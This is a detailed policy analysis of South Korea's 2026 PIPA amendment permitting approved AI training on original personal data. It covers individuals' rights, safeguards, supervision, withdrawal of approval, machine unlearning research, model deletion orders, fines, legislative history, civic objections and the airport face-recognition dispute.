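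Breach notices are now more useful. According to Shin & Kim, an amendment promulgated in March 2026 introduced notices of possible leaks and expanded what a notice must contain, effective 11 September. A phone company that suspects someone has copied its training recordings may therefore have to warn the callers before it knows. The robot firm has no phone numbers for pedestrians, so it would have to publish a notice on its website, which few of them would visit.

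Access is also more complicated for street footage, because when a pedestrian asks to see the video of herself, the firm first has to find her among millions of frames. Face recognition would make this easy, but it would also turn the archive into the tracking tool that the firm promised not to build. It would be better to ask her when and where she met the robot, search only that footage and blur everyone else before showing it to her. Under Article 36, people can demand correction or deletion of their data only after they have had access to it, so if the firm cannot find her footage, she cannot have it deleted.

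Article 37-2 gives people rights over fully automated decisions. As Shin & Kim explains, a person can ask for an explanation or review of such a decision, and can refuse it if it seriously affects their rights or duties. They cannot refuse if the controller clearly told them in advance about automated decisions, for example in a contract, or if a statute clearly provides for such decisions. These rights protect the people a company uses the finished model on. A caller whose voice was used to train a fraud detector gains nothing from Article 37-2 unless the detector later makes a decision about that caller.

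### Finding out and objecting

A right to stop processing is of little use to people who do not know about the processing. The company's privacy policy and the Commission's website will contain some information, but a caller who has no reason to look will not see it. An attentive member of the public could in theory learn of a project before the decision, because Article 6 of the *Enforcement Decree* makes the Commission's meetings open to the public unless the chairperson considers a closed session necessary. Applicants with trade secrets to protect would have reason to request a closed session.

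A caller who suspects that a phone company is using her recordings to develop AI can ask the company, because Article 4 of PIPA gives people the right to confirm whether a controller is processing their data. An approval does not remove this right, and the company could not truthfully answer that it uses the recordings only for complaints. But she has to ask every company that might have recordings of her voice, and ask again later, because a company could get approval the month after it answers.

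Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights makes a more demanding proposal in *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, a January 2026 interview about the AI Basic Act. Jang wants people to have a right to know that a developer is training AI on their data and a right to opt out. Article 37 of PIPA already contains much of the right to opt out. PIPA's protection of the right to know is weaker, especially if the Commission lifts Articles 20 and 20-2.

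If the caller does find out and asks the company to stop, Article 37 generally requires the company to comply. It can refuse on certain grounds, including a special provision in a statute or a risk of unfairly harming someone else's interests. The company may argue that Article 28-12 is such a special provision, because the section's title uses that term. If this argument succeeded, people would lose the right to object to any approved project, even though Article 37 is not on the list of rules that the Commission can lift.

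The argument should fail because Article 28-12 allows a company to train on personal data without first getting consent, but does not require it to use any particular person's recording. A company can nearly always train a speech model without one caller's recording. It might have a better case if so many elderly callers objected that the model could no longer recognize elderly people's speech, but it would need evidence of this and could first try to recruit volunteers.

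Timing may matter more than the grounds for refusal. If the caller objects before training, the company can easily leave out her recordings. If she objects afterwards, the company can delete them from the archive, but the model's parameters will still reflect them. The surest way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without them, which may be very expensive. PIPA does not specify whether deleting a person's data includes changing a model trained on it. If the Commission requires a company to message its customers before training, it could also require a waiting period, perhaps of 30 days, to avoid many of these disputes.

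## Safeguards, supervision and withdrawal of approval

Once training starts, the protection of people's data depends mostly on how carefully the company handles it. BKL explains that a company can meet the safeguards condition with technical, managerial and physical protection, or with other measures suited to a setting such as the cloud.

A hospital with its own server room could choose the first option. Its technical measures might include encryption and disconnecting the training computers from the internet. Managerial measures are rules for staff, such as who may open a scan and who must approve it. Physical measures include a locked room and a ban on taking storage drives home.

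A start-up that rents cloud processors cannot lock the room they are in or choose who works there. It can encrypt its recordings before uploading them and keep the keys itself, but ordinary processors have to decrypt data to train on it, so the start-up still has to trust the cloud provider. Some newer processors also keep data encrypted in memory, and the Commission could require them for the most sensitive projects. In September, 장 expected the decree and the Commission's notices to specify the extra measures for cloud computing. Those measures will largely determine how much the special provisions cost a small developer.

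### A person in charge and control of access

박 reports that the draft decree would require companies to appoint a person in charge. PIPA already requires controllers to have a privacy officer, but a phone company's privacy officer oversees everything from billing to marketing and may not notice that an engineer has copied a thousand calls to a laptop. The head of the AI team would be more likely to notice, but also has a strong interest in keeping the project going. The best choice is probably someone who knows the project well and reports to the privacy officer.

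박 reports strict controls on access and use for high-risk projects. Controls on use limit what people do with data they are allowed to see. An engineer may need to listen to calls to correct the transcripts, but should not look up a neighbour's complaint. Controls on access limit who can see the data in the first place. Training rarely requires anyone to hear a recording, because a program reads the files, so the company could give its staff a small sample to check and keep the rest closed to everyone.

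BKL advises companies to manage data use separately in training, validation (testing the model on data kept out of training) and operation. The separation matters most when the product goes into service, as the Iruda case showed.

### Destroying the data

The draft decree requires companies to destroy unneeded data, but a phone company may still need a recording it made to settle a complaint. The sensible reading is that the company must destroy the training copy and may keep the original only until the complaint is settled.

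Training also leaves the phone company with transcripts, notes on each caller's accent, shortened clips and backups, and its cloud provider may have temporary copies. Deleting the original recordings does not remove these files. The decree should make clear that the duty to delete covers any file from which someone could identify a caller.

However, if the company destroys the recordings early, it can no longer retrain its model to exclude a caller who later objects. Testing whether the model has memorised anything also becomes harder, because the tester has no recordings to compare its output with. The Commission could require the company to finish its memorisation tests before the deletion date and keep the results, which needn't contain any recordings.

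A rule from 2022 may help with data that a company cannot delete cleanly. Shin & Kim described a draft change to the enforcement decree that would count irreversible anonymisation as destruction where technical features make permanent deletion markedly difficult. The government adopted the rule later that year. It suits blockchains, where deleting one entry can break the rest of the record. A developer might also try to apply it to a trained model, but would have to show that nobody could identify a person from the model with reasonable time, cost and technology.

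### Periodic supervision

BKL reads Article 28-13 as requiring the Commission to check periodically whether companies comply with the terms of their approvals, and as letting it demand documents where necessary. 장 writes only that the Commission "can" supervise them, which would leave it free not to check a project after approving it. Neither specifies how often checks should take place, and BKL expects the detailed standards to appear in the decree or a notice.

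The interval between checks should depend on the project. A robot firm that trains one model in a month and deletes its footage may need only one check, soon after the deletion date. A phone company that retrains its speech model every week could, within a year, be doing something very different from what its application described. The Commission's workload will grow, because each approval adds a project to supervise. If it checked each of 100 active projects every six months, it would have to complete about four checks a week while also reviewing new applications.

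장 advises companies to prepare by keeping records of access, use, storage, destruction and internal checks. The statute does not require these records, but a company without them would struggle to answer a demand for documents. An access log can show that a program read 10,000 recordings one night, but not which model it trained or for what purpose. The company should also record each training run, with the version of the data, the resulting model and the product that uses it. Otherwise, neither the company nor the Commission could tell which models to examine if something went wrong.

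Song Kyung-hee said in the PIPC's release that the special provisions let the government and businesses draw up a supervision and management plan "through close cooperation". Cooperation is reasonable for routine checks, since the company knows its systems best. But the PIPC will have approved the project, so finding a serious fault may mean admitting that its review missed something. Staff who did not work on the original review should do at least some of the checks.

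### Five grounds for stopping a project

Article 28-14 gives the Commission little discretion once it finds a serious problem. BKL writes that the Commission must, after deliberation and resolution, restrict the processing of personal data "in its entirety" in any of these cases:

1. The company obtained the approval by false or other improper means.
2. The project does not meet one of the three statutory conditions.
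3. The company does not meet a condition that the Commission attached.
4. The company did not start processing the data within six months of the decision and has no good reason for the delay.
5. Circumstances have changed so much that the project clearly cannot achieve its purpose.

The company must then take the necessary measures without delay and report the results to the Commission. BKL's account does not define "necessary measures" or explain whether a company that corrects the fault can resume the project or must apply again.

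The restriction presumably covers only the use the Commission approved. Otherwise, a hospital that broke a condition on AI training could no longer consult the same scans to treat its patients.

Stopping everything is clearly right if a company lied. The applicant itself compares the original data with the altered data, so it could easily leave out a test in which synthetic faces worked just as well. The company's experiment records would be the best evidence of such an omission, which is another reason to demand them.

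The rule is too blunt for smaller faults. Suppose the robot firm promised to mask every number plate, and its software missed the plates in one afternoon's footage. Under a literal reading of the rule, the firm has not met a condition, so the Commission must stop the whole project. In practice, the Commission would be tempted to overlook the fault. It could avoid having to choose between stopping the project and overlooking the fault by instead requiring the firm to correct any missed plates within, say, 14 days of finding them, so that the firm would breach the condition only if it failed to do so.

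The second ground could also force a company to stop using original data even if it had complied with every term. If better synthetic faces become available while the robot firm is still training on original footage, the firm arguably no longer meets the first condition. It would be fairer to give approvals an end date and ask for new evidence when the company applies for an extension.

The fifth ground applies only if the purpose is clearly impossible to achieve. It might apply if a city banned delivery robots and the firm had nowhere else to use them. A project that is merely late or unprofitable would not qualify.

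South Korea's Administrative Procedures Act generally requires an agency to notify a company and let it respond before deciding against it. That could take weeks, and a developer can train a model in that time. The Commission can use its general powers under PIPA to order a company to temporarily suspend processing, and it should do so when waiting would let the company finish the disputed training.

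### When the model already exists

The hardest case is when the Commission restricts a project after training has finished. The phone company can delete its recordings the same day, but it still has the speech model trained on them, which may be worth far more. If the company can keep the model, losing the approval does it little harm.

BKL's account of Article 28-14 and 박's reports on the draft decree don't mention trained models. The restriction is on processing personal data, so it applies directly to a model only if the model contains personal data. A model that predicts pedestrians' movements would probably count as anonymised and fall outside PIPA. A chatbot that completes a sentence with a customer's phone number has memorised personal data, and PIPA should still apply to that number.

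Many models fall between these two. An attack that costs millions of won today may cost very little in three years, and the company may have sold copies of the model by then. The Commission would have to decide how much effort it can take to extract personal data before a model no longer counts as containing it.

It could avoid some of this uncertainty when it approves the project. For a model that can produce text or speech, the approval could require the company to keep a list of copies, include a right of recall in its sales contracts and save the version from before the training. The saved version would be especially useful for existing products. If the approval ended, the phone company could return to it and keep its service running, losing only the improvement.

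### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain records. Retraining the model from scratch on all the other records achieves this, but is impossible if the company has already destroyed them.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to speed up retraining. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If the phone company used 20 parts and one caller objected, it would need to retrain only the model that had learned from her calls. Compared with complete retraining, the method was 4.63 times as fast on a set of purchase records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. On the much harder ImageNet photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, even with the help of a model already trained on other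 images.

The company would have to set this up before training and keep each caller's recordings in the same part. If one caller's 50 calls were spread over all 20 parts, the method would save nothing. Twenty models that each learn from a small share of the data may also be less accurate than one that learns from all of it. The company would also have to keep the recordings in case of later objections, which conflicts with the duty to destroy them.

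Other methods adjust the finished model without retraining it from scratch. A developer might train a chatbot to give wrong or empty answers about one person, then check that it still answers other questions well. This takes much less computation, but it is hard to know whether the information is gone or merely difficult to extract.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can be made to forget specific training data. The researchers trained models on questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, then tried to make the models forget some of them. Because the authors were fictitious, the researchers could compare the results with models that had never encountered them. None of the methods they tried produced effective unlearning.

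*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that quantization can restore knowledge a model had apparently unlearned. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, often to make the model cheaper to run. The researchers tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten, which rose to 83% after quantization to four bits. The methods had changed the parameters so little that rounding reversed much of the change.

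These experiments date from 2024 and used language models, so newer methods may work better, and unlearning may be easier in a model that only detects pedestrians. The Commission should therefore judge unlearning by its results. A company that claims its chatbot has unlearned a caller's data should test it with many different prompts, compare it with a model trained without that data, and repeat the tests on the version it sells.

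Unlearning is also much more useful when one person objects than when a whole project loses its approval. If the Commission restricts a project built on ten million recordings, unlearning all of them would remove most of what the model learned. Restoring the earlier version or deleting the model would be simpler and easier to verify.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. The best-known orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the numerical face templates it had made without users' express consent, and the face recognition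 models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The company had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the images from its face recognition system and the algorithms it had developed from them, after the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

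In January 2025 the Commission ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model it had built with data on Kakao Pay's users, which Kakao Pay had sent abroad without their consent. The model estimated for Apple whether a customer would have enough money for a payment. The Commission therefore already considers that its general power to order corrective measures can extend to models, though PIPA does not mention deleting them.

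All four orders followed alleged or established violations, so they are a good guide for an approval obtained by deceit. They are a weaker one for a company that trained its model lawfully and broke a condition afterwards. The Commission could distinguish the cases like this:

| Reason for the restriction | Example | What should happen to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | A hospital hid tests in which coded scans worked just as well | Delete it |
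| Statutory condition not met | A speech model repeats callers' addresses | Withdraw it, and delete it if the company cannot correct the fault |
| Attached condition not met | A phone company kept recordings after the deletion date | Usually keep it, but destroy the recordings |
| No start within six months | A robot firm never hired its engineers | No model exists |
| Purpose now impossible | A city bans delivery robots | Keep it only if nobody can recover personal data from it |

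A company has much less to gain from lying to get approval if it knows it will lose the resulting model, but the threat has to be credible. If a hospital already uses the model to detect tumours, deleting it could harm patients who had nothing to do with the deceit. In such a case, the Commission could allow a short period for replacing the model and forbid the developer to sell it to anyone else.

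### Fines and the chief executive

A separate reform of PIPA, in force since 11 September 2026, raised the penalties behind these duties. The ordinary maximum fine remains 3% of revenue, according to CyberEyeQ's *South Korea PIPA Takes Effect* (2026). Under the new Article 64-2(2), the Commission can impose up to 10% of total revenue for repeated or serious violations. Shin & Kim lists three cases:

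- a company repeats a finable violation within three years, intentionally or through gross negligence
- an intentional or grossly negligent violation affects at least 10 million people
- personal data leak because the company did not comply with a corrective order

For a phone company with revenue of 10 trillion won, the maximum rises from 300 billion won to 1 trillion.

BKL mentions no fine specifically for violating the AI special provisions, but a company that goes beyond its approval loses the protection of that approval. If it trains an advertising model on recordings that the Commission approved for a fraud detector, it violates Article 18. PIPA allows a fine of up to 3% for this, and Article 71 also makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won.

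The 10% maximum could also apply. The first two cases Shin & Kim lists cover finable violations in general, so they do not seem to require a leak. A company that deliberately trained on 12 million customers' calls without approval might therefore face it, although the company could argue that the customers suffered no harm. The third case does require a leak, and it is unclear whether a restriction under Article 28-14 counts as a corrective order, so a company that ignored such a restriction and then lost the data might dispute the higher fine.

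Keeping data too long carries a much smaller penalty, usually an administrative fine of up to 30 million won under PIPA for failing to destroy personal data. That is a small amount for a large company, so the risk of having to stop the project is a stronger reason to meet the deletion date.

The final fine may be far below the maximum. 방 (2026), in *700~800명 지정CPO들 '권한' 강화...CEO는 '책임' 강화*, reports that the Commission can reduce the base amount by up to 40% if a company has invested in data protection. Shin & Kim adds that this reduction is not available for intentional or grossly negligent violations, so it should not help a company in either of the first two cases. A company that detects a breach early, reports it promptly and limits the harm can also get a reduction of up to 40%. The increase in the fine for earlier violations has risen from 15% to 20% for one, from 30% to 40% for two,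 and from 30% to 80% for three or more.

Civic groups doubt that the Commission will use the higher maximum. In Open Net Korea's *[Statement] The National Assembly's National Policy Committee Must Include Compensation* (2025), eight organisations point to the fine of 134.8 billion won against SK Telecom, which had leaked the data of more than 23 million users. The fine was about 0.75% of the company's consolidated revenue, when the maximum was 3%, and came to less than 6,000 won per user. According to the statement, the Commission reportedly halved the amount it had first calculated. The groups also object that none of the money goes to the users.

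The reform also makes the business owner or chief executive ultimately responsible for data protection. Neither 방 nor Shin & Kim mentions a personal fine for chief executives, and the 10% applies to the company's revenue. The change should still make it harder for a chief executive to blame an engineer or the privacy officer for a project that went beyond its approval.

Privacy officers gained more authority over staff and budgets and must report to the board. At an estimated 700 to 800 organisations, the board must also vote on appointing, replacing or dismissing the officer. These include large hospitals, universities with at least 20,000 students, and companies with revenue above 180 billion won that process either data on at least a million people or sensitive or unique identification information on at least 50,000. A privacy officer is better able to stop a training run if the AI team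 cannot easily remove them. But the Commission will not fine organisations for breaking the new appointment rules until the end of 2027, so the first approved projects may begin before these arrangements are fully in place.

A bill from Representative Park Min-kyu of the Democratic Party would penalise companies that obstruct investigations of personal data breaches, according to The Korea Herald's *Penalties for obstructing personal data breach probes, stronger sanctions for collusion* (2026). The bill may not help the Commission when a company withholds training records during a periodic check, because these checks can take place without a breach.

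Percentage fines have little effect on small developers. For a start-up with revenue of one billion won, even a 10% fine is only 100 million won, slightly less than Scatter Lab paid over Iruda. If the start-up's main asset is a model trained on other people's recordings, the threat of having to delete it is a much stronger deterrent.

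## The bill's passage and the objections to it

The AI special provisions began as two bills from rival parties. Min Byung-deok of the Democratic Party and nine other members of the National Assembly introduced the first on 31 January 2025. Ko Dong-jin of the conservative People Power Party, who once ran Samsung's mobile phone business, introduced the second with nine colleagues on 13 March. The idea survived the change of government that June, when the Democratic Party, then in opposition, won the presidency.

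### Two bills and one text

In April 2025, four civic groups opposed to the bills sent the National Policy Committee an opinion titled *인공지능 개발 목적이면 개인정보보호 의무는 패스?* ("A pass on data protection duties if the purpose is AI development?"). The groups were the digital information committee of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers; the Institute for Digital Rights; the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet; and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy.

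Both bills let a controller use original personal data for AI development without new consent if it had safeguards and the Commission approved. Both also required an entry in the privacy policy, periodic checks, and a risk assessment for collections of sensitive or unique identification information above a certain size. Ko's bill added a shorter review for projects similar to earlier ones and let controllers publish the main details on a website as a substitute.

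The four groups thought Ko's additions reduced both the Commission's powers and companies' duties. They also wrote that the Commission had reportedly helped draft his bill. If so, it may have accepted weaker powers because it wanted a procedure its staff could keep up with.

The National Policy Committee merged the bills and approved the result on 14 May 2026. The merged text keeps Ko's shorter review but requires the Commission to publish details of every decision. It also seems narrower than the original bills in two ways. It requires a public or social purpose, which is not in the groups' list of the original bills' conditions. The groups also quote a sentence from those bills that let controllers "process" data beyond its original purpose, and under PIPA processing includes giving data to others. According to BKL and Shin & Kim, the merged text permits only "use". This is another reason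 to think that an approval does not let a hospital give its scans to a start-up.

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee cleared the bill on 29 July, after clarifying that the Commission must choose which other rules to set aside. Kyoungsic Min, who leads the privacy professionals' association IAPP in South Korea, described support for the bill as bipartisan. Lee (2026) reported on 13 August, in *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage*, that civic groups were making a last attempt to stop it. The plenary passed it a week later. The National Policy Committee had taken more than 15 months to approve the bills, and the remaining steps took 14 weeks.

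### The case for the amendment

The PIPC and industry argue that good AI models need good data. In its release on the vote, the PIPC says developers must quickly obtain high-quality data from many sources to gain a competitive edge. Industry also complains that altered recordings and images often make poor training data.

Companies would also learn whether they may use the data before they start a project. Now, a phone company that decides for itself that training a speech model is "reasonably related" to handling complaints finds out whether it was right only if somebody complains or the Commission investigates. By then it may have spent two years and several billion won on the model. An investor or a hospital's ethics board could also rely on a decision made under the new procedure in a way that they can't rely on a lawyer's opinion.

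Supporters also have a good argument about supervision. The ministries behind the regulatory sandbox want its projects to succeed, while the Commission's main job is protecting personal data. Someone who distrusts AI companies might reasonably prefer a permanent rule under the Commission to a series of temporary exemptions from the science ministry.

The competitiveness argument is the weakest part of the case for the amendment. The Commission names voice phishing prevention and self-driving robots as sandbox projects that needed original recordings, but its release gives no figures showing how much they improved either product. 권 argues that a sandbox succeeds if its results lead to better laws and guidelines, regardless of how many projects the authorities approve. By that standard, the Commission should have published the robot and phishing results before asking the Assembly for a permanent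 rule. Korean developers also need processors, engineers and customers, and nobody has shown that a lack of access to old customer recordings is what holds them back.

### Use without consent

The four civic groups' main objection is that the law takes the decision about using personal data away from the person it describes. They cite a Constitutional Court judgment of 26 May 2005, which recognised people's right to decide who may know and use information about them, when, and to what extent.

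The judgment is of limited help to the groups because the Court recognised the right but rejected the complaint. The case was about the fingerprints that Koreans give for their resident registration cards and that the police also use. The Court considered the system a proportionate limit on the right. A challenge to the AI special provisions would probably also depend on proportionality. The government could point to the three conditions and the separate review of each project. The challengers could answer that the Assembly had a less intrusive option, which was to require companies to notify people before training and let them opt out.

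The groups also argue that the promised safeguards only repeat ordinary duties. Companies must already keep personal data secure and publish a privacy policy, so the groups see little in the bills that makes up for the loss of consent. This was a fair criticism in 2025, and the draft decree only partly addresses it. Strict access controls and a person in charge of the data are useful, but a careful company would already have both. The requirement that the risk be manifestly low is a real addition, if the Commission takes it seriously.

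The groups also wrote that people would have no opportunity to have their data corrected or deleted, or to stop the processing, but the Act as passed doesn't let the Commission set aside PIPA's articles on those rights. The groups were right, though, that no one has to tell a caller in time for her to use those rights.

Supporters can reply that consent was already failing, since most participants in the online discussion that 최 reported on said it had become a formality. A customer who ticks a box to get a phone contract has not thought much about speech models, so the new law may take away less control than the groups suppose. However, nearly all the same participants cared more about clear notice and a right to refuse, and the Assembly dropped the consent requirement without guaranteeing such notice.

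The groups also argue that if the growth of one industry justifies using people's data for a new purpose, the same reasoning can be applied to the next promising technology. There is already some evidence for this. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's interview *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights points out that the Assembly had previously allowed the use of personal data without consent to develop autonomous vehicles, an exception for one kind of AI that preceded the exception for all AI.

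The National Human Rights Commission, a separate state body, had raised similar concerns about earlier laws. After the 2020 reform introduced the legal category of pseudonymised data, the commission's chairperson, Choi Young-ae, objected that lawmakers had not sufficiently discussed the protection of human rights, according to Jeong, in *Choi Young-ae, Human Rights Commissioner, "Concerns Over Personal Data Misuse"*. In 2025 the commission asked the Assembly to be careful about suspending companies' duties under the AI Basic Act, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). Both statements are about other laws, so they are at most a guide to how the commission might judge this one.

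### A decision moved to the regulator

Kyoungsic Min accepts that the amendment is a pragmatic answer to a shortage of training data, but he objects to how it changes who decides whether a use of data is lawful. Data protection law normally requires the controller to decide this within set limits, and punishes the controller for getting it wrong. Min writes that the amendment "relocates the decision itself to the regulator", and he asks who will supervise the regulator.

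This matters most when something goes wrong, because a company with an approved project will say it only did what the Commission allowed.

The Commission is subject to several outside checks, but none is especially strong. The Assembly can question its chairperson at the annual audit of government, and the Board of Audit and Inspection can examine its work. The President appoints all nine members. Under PIPA, the President's party recommends two of them, the other parties recommend three, and the Prime Minister or the Commission's own chairperson proposes the remaining four. A government that wants more AI projects approved will therefore have had a say in six of the nine appointments.

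Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court more easily than the people whose data is used can. A company that the Commission refuses knows about the decision at once, has an obvious interest in it and can afford a lawyer. Someone who objects to the use of her data has to find out about the approval and then show that it affects her own legal interests. South Korea's Administrative Litigation Act generally requires people to sue within 90 days of learning of a decision and within a year of the decision itself. If only refused companies sue, the Commission will learn that it can avoid lawsuits by approving applications.

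The four groups are also concerned because they don't trust the regulator itself. In their 2025 opinion, they accuse the Commission of interpreting personal data too narrowly, tolerating the mass collection of people's online behaviour without notice or consent, and acting like a ministry for industry. They conclude that it is not qualified to decide on people's behalf.

The Commission's recent record is more mixed than that. It ordered Alipay to destroy a scoring model, and it fined the online retailer Coupang a record 624.681 billion won over data breaches, according to the PIPC's *What's New* page. These decisions show that it will act against large companies after a violation, but they are weaker evidence of how it will treat a well-prepared application from a respected hospital or a national technology champion.

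It is also hard to see why leaving the decision to companies would protect people better, since a company that wants the data would be judging whether its own project is low-risk. Under Min's alternative, which would hold controllers accountable within enforceable limits, the Commission would usually discover a bad decision only after the model existed. Reviewing projects in advance is a sensible precaution when the data is this revealing. The Act's main weakness is that it gives the people whose data is used no part in the review. The Commission could correct much of this by inviting comments on a short summary of each application before it decides.

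### Social benefit and ordinary commerce

Critics fear that "social benefit" will come to include any product that people are willing to buy, and the bill's background gives them some reason to. Shin & Kim explains that demand for the data came from fields with a strong public interest, such as social safety nets and the prevention of disasters and crime, and also from "various new industries". Lawyers for a shopping app could cite that history to argue that the Assembly intended commercial projects to qualify.

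Supporters can point out that nearly every useful AI product is commercial, so excluding profitable projects would exclude most of the beneficial ones. For example, a private company will probably build the software that warns elderly people about fraudulent calls, and it will expect to be paid.

That is a good reason to allow profit but not to count it as the benefit. The Commission could ask who would lose what if the company trained its model on altered data instead. The project has a social benefit if more elderly people would lose their savings, but not if the only loss would be the company's subscription sales. This test would also connect a project's purpose to its need for original data, which the statute treats separately.

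### The recent data breaches

The bill went through the Assembly during an unusually bad period for Korean data security. In April 2025, SK Telecom discovered that attackers had stolen SIM card data. Later that year, Lotte Card lost data on almost three million customers, and criminals used fake base stations to charge small payments to KT subscribers' phones. In November, Coupang disclosed a leak from about 33.7 million accounts, equivalent to roughly two thirds of the country's population.

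Open Net Korea and seven other organisations blamed these breaches on weak incentives to protect data. They wrote in December 2025 that companies had been eager to gather and keep huge amounts of data, including for AI development, but had neglected to invest in security. They argued that the law already required enough of these companies, but that breaking it cost them too little.

None of the four incidents began with an AI training archive, and supporters can fairly say that the data was at risk before anyone considered training on it. An isolated training environment may even be safer than the customer database it was copied from. But the original database would remain, so the copy would give thieves a second target, and a set of ten million recordings prepared for training is easier to steal than the same recordings scattered across old complaint files.

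The Assembly did respond to the breaches before it passed the AI special provisions. On 12 February 2026, it passed the reform that raised the maximum fine, according to Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*. The Coupang fine, more than four times SK Telecom's, also weakens the argument that breaches cost companies nothing.

Fines go to the state, though, and victims are still poorly protected. Under Article 51 of PIPA, consumer organisations can bring a collective action to stop a violation but not to claim damages, and they must first attempt collective mediation. Open Net Korea and the other groups point out that of the 38 OECD countries, only South Korea, Switzerland and Türkiye lack a collective procedure that includes compensation. They asked the National Policy Committee to add damages to the bill on fines after its subcommittee had left the proposal out.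 If a phone company's training archive leaked, each caller would have to sue separately, probably for less than the lawyer's fee.

In July 2026 the government proposed a different route to compensation, which it announced alongside its plan for the AI exception. A company responsible for a leak could avoid legal penalties by offering adequate compensation and a plan to prevent another leak (이, *정부, 개인정보 유츨사고에 동의의결제 도입 추진*, 2026). Victims might be paid sooner under such a settlement than after years in court. But a company deciding whether to train on original data would have less to fear from a leak if it knew it could negotiate its way out of a fine, so the Commission should be slow to offer settlements for leaks from approved projects.

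The breaches are a stronger argument for screening applicants than for rejecting the scheme. SK Telecom and KT have some of the country's largest archives of customer data and are also developing AI models, so they are the kind of company that might apply. The Commission could require any applicant with a serious breach in the past three years to pass an independent security test first. BKL does not list past breaches among the statutory conditions, but the decree's standard for safeguards could cover them.

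### The airport face images

South Korea has already had a large dispute over a government project to develop AI using original personal data. The Ministry of Justice wanted a system for airport immigration halls that would recognise travellers' faces, track their movements in real time and detect "abnormal" or "suspicious" behaviour. Private technology companies trained their models for the project on about 170 million immigration records, which included face images and nationalities.

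The travellers didn't know about the project, which became public through press reports in October 2021. The ministry abandoned the system after civic groups protested, but the training had already taken place. Jang said in the interview for the Heinrich Böll Foundation that several competing firms had used the records, and that testing included comparing error rates for people of different nationalities and physical characteristics. The companies later obtained intellectual property rights from the work and advertised exports of the technology to the United States.

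In April 2022 the Commission largely accepted what the ministry had done. It decided that training the models fell within immigration screening, the purpose for which the ministry had collected the images, and that the companies had acted as the ministry's contractors. It fined the ministry one million won for failing to publish information about the contractors.

The travellers had no more success with other challenges. Civic groups also filed a constitutional complaint, applied for dispute mediation and requested a public audit. Complainants had to show that the companies had used records about them personally, but the government refused to give them the information they needed to prove this. In 2026 the Constitutional Court dismissed the complaint because the project had ended, so there was no continuing violation to stop.

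#### Whether the new procedure would have stopped it

Article 28-12 covers the use of data beyond its original purpose. In 2022 the Commission found that the ministry had stayed within that purpose, so by the same reasoning the ministry would not have had to apply under the article. The three conditions, the risk factor assessment and the duty to publish would then have been irrelevant.

This is a serious gap, because any controller that can describe AI training as part of its original purpose can avoid the new procedure. The Commission was stricter in the Iruda case a year earlier, when it refused to accept that "new service development" covered training a chatbot. The cases differ, since the immigration authorities collected the images under a statute, while Scatter Lab relied on a vague notice to its users. Still, travellers showing a passport at the border have no more reason to expect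 that their faces will train a behaviour-tracking system than Science of Love users had to expect that their data would train a chatbot.

If the Commission now took a narrower view and made the ministry apply, the ministry could probably show that it needed original images for face matching, because a model has to learn how the same person looks in different photographs and can't do that from blurred faces. The ministry would have to test synthetic faces first. Border security would count as a public interest.

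The application should still fail on risk. It would cover biometric data that a vast number of people could not refuse to provide, and the finished system would watch travellers like them and mark some as suspicious. A false alarm could lead to questioning or a missed flight, and the model might make more mistakes about some nationalities than others. Even with a perfectly secure computer room, that risk is very hard to call manifestly low. The ministry might instead get approval for a model that uses far fewer images and only checks whether travellers match their own passport photographs.

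On the better reading of the Act, the companies could process the images as the ministry's contractors but could not use them for their own products. This limit would not automatically prevent them from keeping and exporting the trained algorithms. To prevent that, the Commission would have to add a condition about who owns the models and where they may be used.

The publication requirement would make the greatest practical difference. The Commission would have to announce its decision and a summary of the risks, so civic groups could object before the companies had finished training instead of learning about it from newspapers afterwards. But a traveller could not learn from the summary whether the dataset included her face. If the government again refused to disclose this, she would have the same difficulty in court as the complainants did.

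### Disagreements about facts and values

Suppose a hospital trains a model on old, unaltered scans, and it detects tumours much better than a model trained on altered ones. The hospital deletes the training copies on time, and nobody ever recovers a patient's record from the model. This project should satisfy people who opposed the amendment because they doubted the need for original data or expected leaks. People who believe patients should decide what happens to their own scans would still object, because no one asked the patients.

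Much of the public argument is factual, and evidence could settle more of it than either side tends to admit. Developers can measure how much performance they lose by using altered data, and security researchers can test whether a model repeats its training data. The four groups' belief that the Commission will approve almost anything is a prediction that can be checked against a few years of published decisions. A high approval rate alone would not prove them right, since weak applicants may withdraw or never apply. It would be stronger evidence if the Commission approved projects for which the applicant had tried only crude blurring, or if it never attached a condition that burdened a company.

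Experiments can't show whether national competitiveness is a good enough reason to use someone's private conversation without asking, or whether a public body's decision is an acceptable substitute for that person's own. Both sides could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about the bill. The Commission and industry mostly treat personal data as something society can put to good use if it controls the dangers. The civic groups see it as information about a person's life and object to treating it like common property.

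The requirement of a manifestly low risk involves both kinds of disagreement. A tester might estimate that a speech model could expose the addresses of one in a million callers. Whether that risk is low enough depends on how one weighs the callers' interests against the benefit to others, and a woman hiding from a violent former husband may see it differently from the average caller. The Commission should therefore publish its reasons for accepting a risk along with the estimate.

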